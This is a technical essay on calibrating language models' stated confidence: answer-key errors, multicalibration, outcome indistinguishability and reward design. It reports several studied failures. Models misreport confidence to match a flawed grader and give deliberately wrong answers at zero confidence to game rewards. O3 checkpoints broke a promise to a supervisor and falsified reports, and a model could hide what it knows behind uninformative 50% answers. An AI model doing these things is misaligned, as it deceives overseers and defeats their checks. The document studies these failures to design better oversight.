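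- If she marks the answer correct: [(1 − e)R − eW]/(1 − 2e).
- If she marks it wrong: [(1 − e)W − eR]/(1 − 2e).

For a report of 95% and an error rate of 10%, the score is −0.11 if the supervisor marks the answer correct and 1.015 if she marks it wrong. When the answer is correct, she marks it correct nine times in ten, so the average score is 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × 1.015 = 0.0025, the same Brier score that a perfect key would have given. The average for a wrong answer is 0.9025, which also matches. The model's best policy is therefore again to report its belief.

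Correcting for errors in the key makes each score noisier. If the key has a 10% error rate, the score for an answer with a 95% chance of being right has about four times the variance it would have with a perfect key. At a 40% error rate, it has about 127 times the variance. At 50%, the marks contain no information and the correction formula divides by zero.

The correction also depends on the error rate d that the supervisor assumes. The model's best report is (m − d)/(1 − 2d), or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. The table shows what happens when the true rate is 10%.

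| Model's belief | Best report if she assumes 0% | If she assumes 5% | If she assumes 10% | If she assumes 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 70% | 66% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 26% | 23% | 20% | 16% |

If the supervisor assumes too low an error rate for her answer key, she removes only part of the distortion the errors cause. Assuming too high a rate rewards exaggeration, so a model that is 95% sure scores best by claiming certainty.

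The supervisor can estimate her answer key's error rate by having experts recheck some of her marks, but they need to recheck enough of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that having an automated judge mark more answers doesn't remove the uncertainty from the human check. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero. An estimate made on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the estimate assumes the judge errs equally often on both. Liu and Chen's method can also estimate the rates without any key, from agreement between reporters whose errors are independent.

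Real errors in an answer key are often not random. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Adjusting the score by one average error rate would correct too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

### Systematic errors

A systematic error depends on the question or the answer, so a model may be able to predict it. For example, if the supervisor took her key from an outdated textbook, a model that has learned both the subject and the textbook can work out which answers in the key are wrong.

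The model's best report is m, the probability that the supervisor will mark the answer correct. If her errors are random, m is a fixed function of the model's belief that the answer is correct, so she can recover that belief from the report. If her errors are systematic, m depends on everything the model knows about the question and about her, and it may be unrelated to that belief.

If a model assigns 95% probability to a correct answer but is certain that the key will mark it wrong, honestly reporting 95% gives a squared-error loss of 0.95², or 0.9025, while reporting 0% gives a loss of zero. The model still has a reason to underreport when it is less certain about the key. If it assigns an 80% probability to the answer being marked wrong, its best report is 20%, with an expected loss of 0.16, compared with 0.7225 for reporting 95%.

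Surrogate scoring with an average error rate makes the problem worse. At an assumed rate of 10%, a report of 95% on this answer scores 1.015 and a report of 0% scores −0.125, so the method penalises the honest report by 1.14 more than the dishonest one.

### Why the key cannot reveal the problem

A model that always reports m is perfectly calibrated against the key, by definition. Suppose two models give the same 1,000 answers, each with a 95% chance of being right. The key is accurate for 900 of them, but for the other 100 it follows the old textbook and marks the answer wrong. One model reports its belief of 95% every time. The other predicts the key, reporting 95% on the 900 and 0% on the 100. These are their expected results, ignoring sampling error:

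| Model | Brier score against the key | ECE against the key | Brier score against the truth | ECE against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its belief | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Predicts the key | 0.043 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.095 |

The supervisor sees only the two columns for the key, so she would conclude that the honest model is overconfident and that the other model is better calibrated and better informed. Marking more answers with the same key would only make her more confident in these conclusions.

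In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and may also accept some wrong ones. The training record, including the model's parameters, has the same probability distribution whether or not any accepted answers are wrong. Any alarm based only on that record is therefore equally likely to go off in either case.

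### What an expert-checked subset can reveal

Outside information about correctness removes this limit. In the example, 95 of the 1,000 answers are correct but have a stated confidence of 0%. If an expert checks 30 answers chosen at random, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these 95, and one is enough to refute a stated probability of zero. If the key had such errors on only 1% of questions, she would need to check about 314 answers to have the same chance.

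The sample of answers the expert checks should cover the whole range of confidence, because a model that also chooses its answers could give the textbook's wrong answer at 100% confidence, which the Brier score doesn't penalize either. The model must also be unable to tell which answers the expert will check, or it could be honest only on those.

Having an expert check some answers reveals misreporting better than it deters it. Suppose the expert's verdict replaces the key's on a random quarter of answers. If the AI is 95% confident in a correct answer that the key marks wrong, the chance of a "correct" mark rises from 0 to 0.25 × 0.95, so the best report is still only 24%. If the supervisor instead scored only the answers the expert had checked, the best report would be 95%, assuming the expert makes no errors.

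Moya and colleagues use audits more directly, adding a correction during training to counteract the errors the audits find. They tested this on a digit-replacement task whose checker covered only the last two digits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and applied the correction, 95.2% were correct. However, they trained the model to give correct answers and did not study its stated confidence.

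An expert check can show that a model's confidence follows the answer key where the key is wrong, but not why. The model may know the right answer and be predicting the key, or it may have learned the error from the same textbook as the supervisor and honestly believe it. To tell these apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

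### Whether training favours predicting the grader

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, found that the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. It warned that this might not last, because superhuman models should be very good at imitating human supervisors and so might learn their errors too.

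Egashira and colleagues found that the kind of error matters more in training than its initial rate. They trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, and the model's true accuracy fell almost to zero. So training can reinforce whatever a faulty checker accepts, but the model may only have picked up a rewarded habit, without any idea of what the checker would accept.

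*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives more weight to its grader's preferences than to another authority's. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If each copy then shows more of the behaviour its grader supposedly rewards than the other copy does, the model gives the grader more weight than the other authority. The documents need to set the two authorities against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it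 too.

They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. On harmless choices of coding style, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

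The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 percentage points on one coding choice, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

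This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants, but it comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Results were also mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively before models acted on them reliably, so finding no effect in a new model could simply mean that the documents had failed to instill the beliefs. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

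None of these tests measured stated confidence. A closer test would use documents to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which answers the key marks correct, then ask both for their confidence in the same answers. If the documents didn't indicate which answers are true, a difference in confidence between the copies would suggest that the model reports how it expects the key to mark the answers.

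## Testing calibration within groups of questions

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still mislead a supervisor about the questions she cares about. Suppose it states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its ECE is zero. Half of the questions are about history and half about chemistry. The model gets 450 of the 500 history questions right (90%), but only 350 of the 500 chemistry questions (70%). It is underconfident by 10 points in history and overconfident by 10 points in chemistry, and the two gaps cancel in the total.

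Chance can't explain these gaps, because both counts are 5.6 standard deviations from the 400 right answers that 80% confidence implies. The model may be unable to tell that it is weaker in chemistry, or it may be 70% confident in chemistry and 90% confident in the other subject but report the average for both. In either case, someone who consults it only on chemistry will trust it too much.

### Multicalibration

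Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. A model meets it for a chosen collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection and every stated confidence q,

Pr(answer is correct | stated confidence = q and the question is in S) = q.

In practice the supervisor allows a small gap, α, between stated confidence and accuracy, and skips combinations of group and confidence level that contain too few answers. The groups can overlap, so a chemistry question that is written in Spanish and needs a long calculation counts in all three groups.

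Multicalibration comes from research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right on average, but it hurts the members who would repay. If the lender could identify those members from its own data, multicalibration requires it to give them accurate probabilities too.

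A group counts only if someone could have recognized its members before learning the outcomes. "Questions the model gets wrong" is not a fair group, because calibration within it would require perfect foresight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days in a city, where it then rains on eight of them. The mayor could complain that 80% was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have told in advance which days those would be. At the other extreme, if every question formed its own group, multicalibration would require the exact probability for each one, so a supervisor has to settle for something in between.

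### How the algorithm works

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces multicalibrated probabilities from a set of checked answers. Applied to a model's stated confidence, it leaves the model alone and corrects the numbers afterwards, so it tells the supervisor how to read them. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Round the stated confidence for each checked answer to a grid, such as multiples of 5%.
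2. For every group and every confidence level, compare the confidence with the share of answers that were right.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that group at that level by the size of the gap.
4. Return to step 2 with the new numbers, and stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

In the example, the groups are history and chemistry. The algorithm finds that history answers given with 80% confidence were right 90% of the time, so it changes their confidence to 90%. It then changes the confidence of the chemistry answers to 70%, searches again, finds no gap between confidence and accuracy, and stops.

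| After this step | History | Chemistry | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Shift history up | 90% | 80% | 0.155 |
| Shift chemistry down | 90% | 70% | 0.150 |

The algorithm has to keep searching because groups overlap. Shifting the history answers also changes some of the answers in any group that shares questions with history, which can create a new gap there.

By repeating its checks, the algorithm also finds combinations of groups that nobody listed. Suppose half of the questions in each subject are short, and the model's accuracy is 5 percentage points above its subject average on short questions and 5 points below it on long ones. The supervisor adds "short" and "long" to her groups. After the first two shifts, only history answers have 90% confidence, so checking short questions at that level checks only short history questions. The algorithm finds that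 95% of those answers were right and raises their confidence to 95%. It ends with four confidence levels, 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, and a Brier score of 0.1475.

The Brier score can also be used to show that the algorithm stops. Each shift takes one group's answers at one confidence level and replaces their confidence, v, with the share that were right, m. This removes their calibration gap and lowers the overall Brier score by w(v − m)², where w is their share of all answers. For both history and chemistry, the drop is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Because the score can't fall below zero, the algorithm can make only a limited number of shifts of any given size. If the supervisor ignores gaps under 5 points and combinations of group and confidence level with under 10% of the answers, each shift lowers the score by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. Leaving rounding aside, the algorithm can then make at most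 640 shifts from a starting score of 0.16.

The confidences were calibrated overall before and after the correction, so the whole improvement from 0.16 to 0.15 is in resolution. The correction could improve resolution because it used new information, the subject of the question, in addition to the stated confidence. The earlier point that statistical correction cannot improve resolution applies to corrections that use only the stated confidence.

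The supervisor needs relatively few extra checked answers to add more groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a guarantee for unseen cases in which the number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles it. The algorithm's search time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Greater precision requires many more answers, with each halving of the tolerance multiplying the number needed by about 45.

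### Results with language models

With a limited record, the algorithm may correct for apparent miscalibration that is only noise. If a supervisor tests 20 groups at five confidence levels, she makes 100 comparisons, and even a perfectly calibrated model will show, on average, four or five gaps of more than two standard deviations.

This happened in an early application to language models. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues tested four small, now dated models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to the word "True", rather than its stated confidence. To form groups, they clustered similar questions or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it required high-school knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, the raw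 probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.305. The basic multicalibration algorithm lowered it to 0.252, but ordinary calibration methods that ignored the groups did better, at about 0.23.

Detommaso and colleagues then made the algorithm less sensitive to noise. Their version corrects all answers above or below a given confidence together, which makes the sets larger, and rescales the probabilities instead of shifting them by a constant. It stops when the Brier score on a separate set of answers no longer improves. These changes lowered the Brier score on MMLU to 0.225, slightly better than ordinary calibration. Within subjects, how much the algorithm helped depended on which ordinary method it replaced. For law, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was about 36 points before correction and 9 after the improved algorithm. An ordinary method that corrects each confidence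 level separately left a gap of about 22 points. Another, which rescales all the probabilities with a single formula, left about 10. The improved algorithm had smaller errors than the rescaling method in all 16 subject areas, often by very little, and smaller errors than the method that corrects each level separately in 12.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) found a similar trade-off in simulations. Using more groups and finer confidence levels improved calibration but could slightly worsen prediction error when it split the data into many small sets. Choosing when to stop boosting by cross-validation, which tests each candidate stopping point on data held out from the fitting, worked well throughout.

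The choice of groups matters as much as the algorithm. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started with a separate predictor of whether the model's answers were right, which was already multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers that the predictor gave a 70% to 80% chance of being right, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, even though average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

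Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups for features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. A language model labelled these features in each piece of reasoning. Compared with using topics alone, adding these groups cut the Brier score on held-out questions by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question-answering tests, and calibration by topic stayed about the same. Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm was not given the topics.

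The method only needs the labelled features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors, even if that reasoning doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores as a training reward, so the model has no incentive to manipulate its reasoning. If a supervisor did reward the model for these scores, the correlation she relies on could disappear. The main results also come from a single small model.

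Calibration can also differ greatly between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which measured confidence from models' internal layers rather than from their words, found that LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English. Testing it only on English questions would have missed its poorer calibration in other languages. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

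Multicalibration tests only the groups that someone has specified. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) addresses this by searching for miscalibrated regions that a supervisor has not thought to look for. Even a good search can find only patterns that the searcher can recognize.

### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the same standard in terms of tests instead of groups. The question is whether anyone could use real outcomes to refute a set of probabilities. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with two worlds. In the natural world, the supervisor sees questions with their real outcomes. In the simulated world, a weighted coin flip decides each outcome, so if the model stated 80%, its answer counts as right with probability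 80%, whether or not it is actually right.

A test looks at a case from one of the two worlds and either accepts or rejects it. The model's probabilities are outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr(A accepts a natural case) − Pr(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε.

One possible test accepts a case if the question is about history and the answer is right. In the example, it accepts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of natural cases. If the model states 80% on everything, the test accepts 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of simulated cases. The difference is 5 points, so the model fails the test at any tolerance below 0.05. After the model's stated confidence on history questions is corrected to 90%, the test accepts 45% of both natural and simulated cases.

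Dwork and colleagues prove that this standard is equivalent to multicalibration if the tests can see the model's probabilities. The argument runs in both directions:

- **From groups to tests.** For any group and confidence level, there is a test that accepts a case if the question is in the group, the confidence is at that level and the answer is right. Its acceptance rates in the two worlds differ by the share of cases in that combination times the calibration gap. For history this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If no test can find a difference, there is no gap.
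- **From tests to groups.** At any confidence level, a test accepts some questions when the answer is right and some when it is wrong. Call these two groups S₁ and S₀. The difference between the test's acceptance rates is the gap in S₁ minus the gap in S₀, each multiplied by the group's share of cases. If neither group has a gap, the test cannot tell the worlds apart.

The translation keeps the tests about as complex as the groups, so a supervisor who has checked calibration in every group she can recognize has in effect run every test of this kind that she can run.

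In the simulated world the model's probabilities are correct by construction, so acting on them is the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues use tests that compare the losses from acting on the probabilities with the losses from some other decision rule. If a model passes these tests, the comparison gives nearly the same result in both worlds, so acting on its probabilities in the natural world is at most slightly worse than following the other rule.

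### Four levels of access

The strength of a test depends on how much of the model the supervisor can examine. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival and distinguish four levels of access. For each level, the table gives the size, in elementary operations, of a predictor that can pass. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of queries a test can make, d is the length of a question's description, and c is a constant that may differ between rows.

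| Access | What the supervisor can use | Predictor size that is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Questions and their outcomes | c × s/ε² |
| Predictions | Also the model's probability for each of those questions | c × s/ε² |
| Queries | Also its probability for any other question she chooses | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | Also the full program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

For any fixed class of tests, some predictor of bounded size will pass, and the bound does not depend on how complex the real process behind the outcomes is.

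If the supervisor sees only outcomes and not individual predictions, she can check whether the model's average confidence in each group matches the share of right answers. This is a weaker standard called multiaccuracy. Suppose every answer in a group has a 50% chance of being right, but the model states 100% confidence on a random half and 0% on the rest. The model passes because its average confidence is correct. If the supervisor can see the individual predictions, she can easily show that they are wrong, because only half of the answers given 100% confidence are right.

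Queries make the tests much more powerful, because the supervisor can use the model's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. Suppose the model makes claims about how many groups of five people in a large network all know each other. Counting these groups directly may take the supervisor too long, but she can ask, for each person, how many such groups of four there are among that person's acquaintances, then add up the answers and divide by five. She can get each number by asking yes-or-no questions about its binary digits. Other tests check the claims about groups of four against claims about groups of three, and so on down to pairs, which she can count herself. Dwork and colleagues build their tests from a chain like this, using problems for which the supervisor can recover the right answer even if the model answers a small share of her queries incorrectly.

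A model then has to solve very hard problems to pass tests that need fairly little computation. At a tolerance of 0.1, and with the constants set to 1, a predictor 100 times the size of the largest test is enough if the supervisor sees only outcomes and predictions. If each test can make two queries, the multiple rises to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. These are upper limits on the size needed, but Dwork and colleagues show that some of the increase is unavoidable. If counting groups like those above is as hard as computer scientists believe, there are tests taking roughly d³ steps that no predictor can pass unless its running time grows as d to a power proportional to 1/ε.

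Dwork and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing a risk-prediction program, such as those used in US courts, should at least be able to query it. A supervisor who can ask a language model her own questions has this kind of access. If she has only a developer's record of past answers and confidences, she is limited to outcomes and predictions.

### When the model knows more than the supervisor

Dwork and colleagues illustrate a limit of all these tests with a case in which nature is deterministic. The outcome is certain to be 1 for half of the questions and 0 for the other half, but no efficient observer can guess which half a question belongs to meaningfully better than chance. A predictor that states 50% for every question then passes every efficient test, because about half of the outcomes are 1 in any sizeable group that such an observer can pick out.

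Dwork and colleagues regard 50% as the best feasible account of such a world, since the outcomes might as well be random to an observer with limited computing power. This is less reassuring when the observer is supervising a model that has abilities she lacks, because the model may be able to detect a pattern that she can't.

Suppose a questioner asks a model for the probability that each of 1,000 very large numbers has an even number of prime factors. She can't factor the numbers, and she sees no pattern in the correct answers even after someone gives them to her. Suppose also that the model has a fast factoring method and uses it to get every answer. If it still states 50% each time, it misreports its belief on all 1,000 questions, yet it is calibrated overall and within every group she can recognize. She can't distinguish its record from that of a model with no information about the answers.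 Its Brier score is 0.25 when it could have been zero, but she can't tell that zero was possible.

In this case the supervisor has a perfect answer key, so checking more answers would not help. She needs either tests that can recognize the pattern, perhaps with help from another capable model, or a way to test the model using its own abilities. Access to the code could allow the second approach. If the program contains a factoring routine, a test could run it and use the result to tell real outcomes from coin flips. But she would first have to find the routine, which may be very difficult in a large neural network. Dwork and colleagues warn that learning can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will detect.

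### Moving to a new population of questions

Research on multicalibration also partly answers whether calibration on checked questions carries over to unchecked ones. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, studied this for surveys and medical data. In their setting, researchers know the outcomes in one population, the source, and want to estimate the average outcome in another, the target.

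Suppose that in the new population 20% of the questions are about history and 80% are about chemistry. If the model is still right 90% of the time in history and 70% in chemistry, it will be right on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% of the questions. The original confidence of 80% is now 6 points too high. The corrected numbers average 74%, although the algorithm used no data from the new population.

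The general result depends on two conditions. Here x stands for the recorded features of a question, such as its subject, and w(x) is the share of target questions that have those features, divided by the share of source questions that do. In the example, w is 0.4 for history and 1.6 for chemistry.

1. For any given features, the chance of a right answer must be the same in the source and the target.
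2. The collection of groups must include the weights w(x). Kim and colleagues allow "weighted groups" for this purpose, in which some questions count more than others.

The proof is short. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the corrected confidence. Under the first condition, an average over the target equals a weighted average over the source, so

share right in target − average confidence in target = average over source of w(x)(y − q).

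If the weights are in the collection, multicalibration on the source keeps the right-hand side between −α and α.

If the weights are not in the collection, the result is weaker. The usual method is to estimate the weights from unlabelled data on both populations and reweight the source to resemble the target. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of the multicalibrated predictor is at most the error of this method, plus α, plus the average distance between the true and estimated weights. This last term can be large if the new population differs in ways the groups don't capture, for example if it has harder chemistry questions and nobody recorded difficulty.

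The guarantee ensures only that average confidence in the target matches average accuracy, and multiaccuracy is enough for that. It does not ensure that answers given with 90% confidence will be right 90% of the time. For this stronger result, Ye and Li require the predictor to be multicalibrated on the source for every product of a weight function and a test that the supervisor wants to apply in the target. She therefore has to check each group and confidence level under each reweighting of the questions she wants to prepare for. The tolerance then grows by a constant times the distance between the true weights and the nearest ones in the collection.

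Rare groups also weaken the guarantee. If a group makes up 5% of the source and all of the target, its weight is 20. An average error of 1 percentage point in the source could then become a gap of 20 percentage points in the target.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys, with about 20,000 adults in each. They used one survey (the source) to estimate the share of people in the other (the target) who died within 15 years. The rate was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, so using the source rate directly gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary machine-learning predictor reduced it to 1.1, and a multicalibrated version of that predictor reduced it to 0.5. Multicalibration also reduced the predictor's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points in people aged 75 and over.

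A second experiment, on voting, shows how much the choice of groups matters. The researchers created artificial target populations that differed more and more from the source. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees had low error when a decision tree also described the difference between the populations, but considerable error when a logistic formula described it.

For a supervisor of a language model, the source is the set of questions she can check, and the target is the set of unresolvable questions, which she can't. The first condition then requires the model to be right equally often on checkable and unresolvable questions with the same recorded features. This may not hold, because questions can be unresolvable due to difficulties nobody has recorded, or because they concern matters on which the training data are systematically wrong. She can't solve this by adding "unresolvable"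 as a feature, since none of her checked questions would have it and the weight would be infinite. Detommaso and colleagues similarly warn that their guarantees cover only prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, not prompts designed to defeat the calibration.

She can still test a similar change, for example by correcting the model's confidence using questions that were easy to check, then trying the corrected numbers on questions that took experts months to settle. If the numbers are poorly calibrated there, she has good reason not to trust them on questions that nobody has settled. If they are well calibrated, the first condition becomes more plausible, but she still can't verify it for the questions she most wants to ask.

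## Choosing a reward that trains a model to state its confidence

A supervisor can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards or train the model to state better numbers. Developers already use reinforcement learning to improve models' answers to checkable questions, so the simplest way to train this is to change the reward. But some rewards that look sensible teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

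### Why a binary reward encourages guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model believes with probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p, whatever confidence it states. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model does better by guessing, even when its best answer has only a 5% chance of being right. Stating 99% confidence in that guess would not lower its expected reward.

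In theory this reward favors neither underconfidence nor overconfidence, but in practice models end up overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% of the test questions right, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same scores. Before training, the model's ECE was worse, at 0.53, because it was nearly as confident but right only 39.7% of the time. A binary reward can therefore lower ECE by raising accuracy, without making the stated confidence any more informative.

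Damani and colleagues asked this model for its confidence only after training. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model state its confidence throughout training. The binary reward still produced the most overconfidence of the eight rewards they compared for overconfidence.

### Why a scoring rule is not enough by itself

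The supervisor could instead reward the model for a low Brier score. Under this rule, the model scores best on any given answer by reporting its confidence honestly. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), which is zero both when the answer is certainly right and when it is certainly wrong. The model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, which is much easier than finding an answer that is certainly right.

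Damani and colleagues tried this on the model they had already trained for accuracy. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all zero, so it was perfectly calibrated even though its answers were useless. It reported its confidence in these answers correctly, but it had stopped giving the answers it thought most likely.

One remedy is to let the reward change how the model assesses its confidence but not how it answers. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. The other remedy is to reward correctness and calibration together.

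### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their combined reward RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%, while a wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. Both earn 0 at 0% confidence.

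The proof that this reward works needs only the formula for the expected Brier score given earlier, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is p minus that amount:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, since any other q lowers that reward by the square of the difference. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer it thinks most likely to be right. If it gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0.

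The RLCR reward gives a model less reason to improve on hard questions than a binary reward does. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected binary reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. Going from 90% to 95% adds about 0.09 under RLCR.

### Why log loss fails

Log loss is another strictly proper scoring rule, and machine-learning researchers use it more often than the Brier score. If the supervisor subtracts it from the correctness reward, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where ln is the natural logarithm. An honest model then has an expected reward of

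p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At a belief of 50%, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence close to zero, which earns almost exactly 0. A genuine attempt earns more than that only if the model's belief is above about 65%.

Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem. An honest model's expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any belief below 50%. The table gives the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer and reports its belief. In every column, the model could instead earn 0, or arbitrarily close to 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

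| Belief | Correctness only | RLCR | Correctness minus doubled Brier | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

### A general test for rewards

Tan and colleagues call this kind of gaming "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. A right answer given with confidence q earns a reward of f(q), and a wrong one earns g(q). The supervisor wants two things.

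First, reporting the belief should be the model's best policy. The expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q), and for this to be highest at q = p, its slope there must be zero. This requires a single function k, which is never negative, such that

f′(q) = (1 − q)k(q) and g′(q) = −q k(q).

The slope of the expected reward is then (p − q)k(q), so the expected reward rises until q reaches p and does not rise after that. The larger k(q) is, the more strongly the reward discourages misreporting near confidence q. The value of k is 2 everywhere for RLCR and zero everywhere for the binary reward, which is why the binary reward has no effect on stated confidence.

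Second, a better answer should never earn less. An honest model's expected reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). Its slope is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel under the first condition. This difference is smallest at the lowest confidence, since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases. The supervisor therefore only has to check that, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

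Under RLCR, a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence, though both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. The supervisor can multiply the penalty by any weight up to 1 without causing this problem. With a larger weight m, the model can expect to gain by deliberately answering wrong at zero confidence whenever it believes its best answer has less than a 1 − 1/m chance of being right.

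Log loss fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. But a model that states whole percentages cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. Tan and colleagues treated the lowest confidence as about 0.5% and gave log loss a weight of about 0.19, which removes any incentive to game the reward within that range. They observed no gaming, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with the binary reward.

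### Evidence of gaming

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When the reward was correctness minus log loss, the trained model gave the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log-loss reward did not collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

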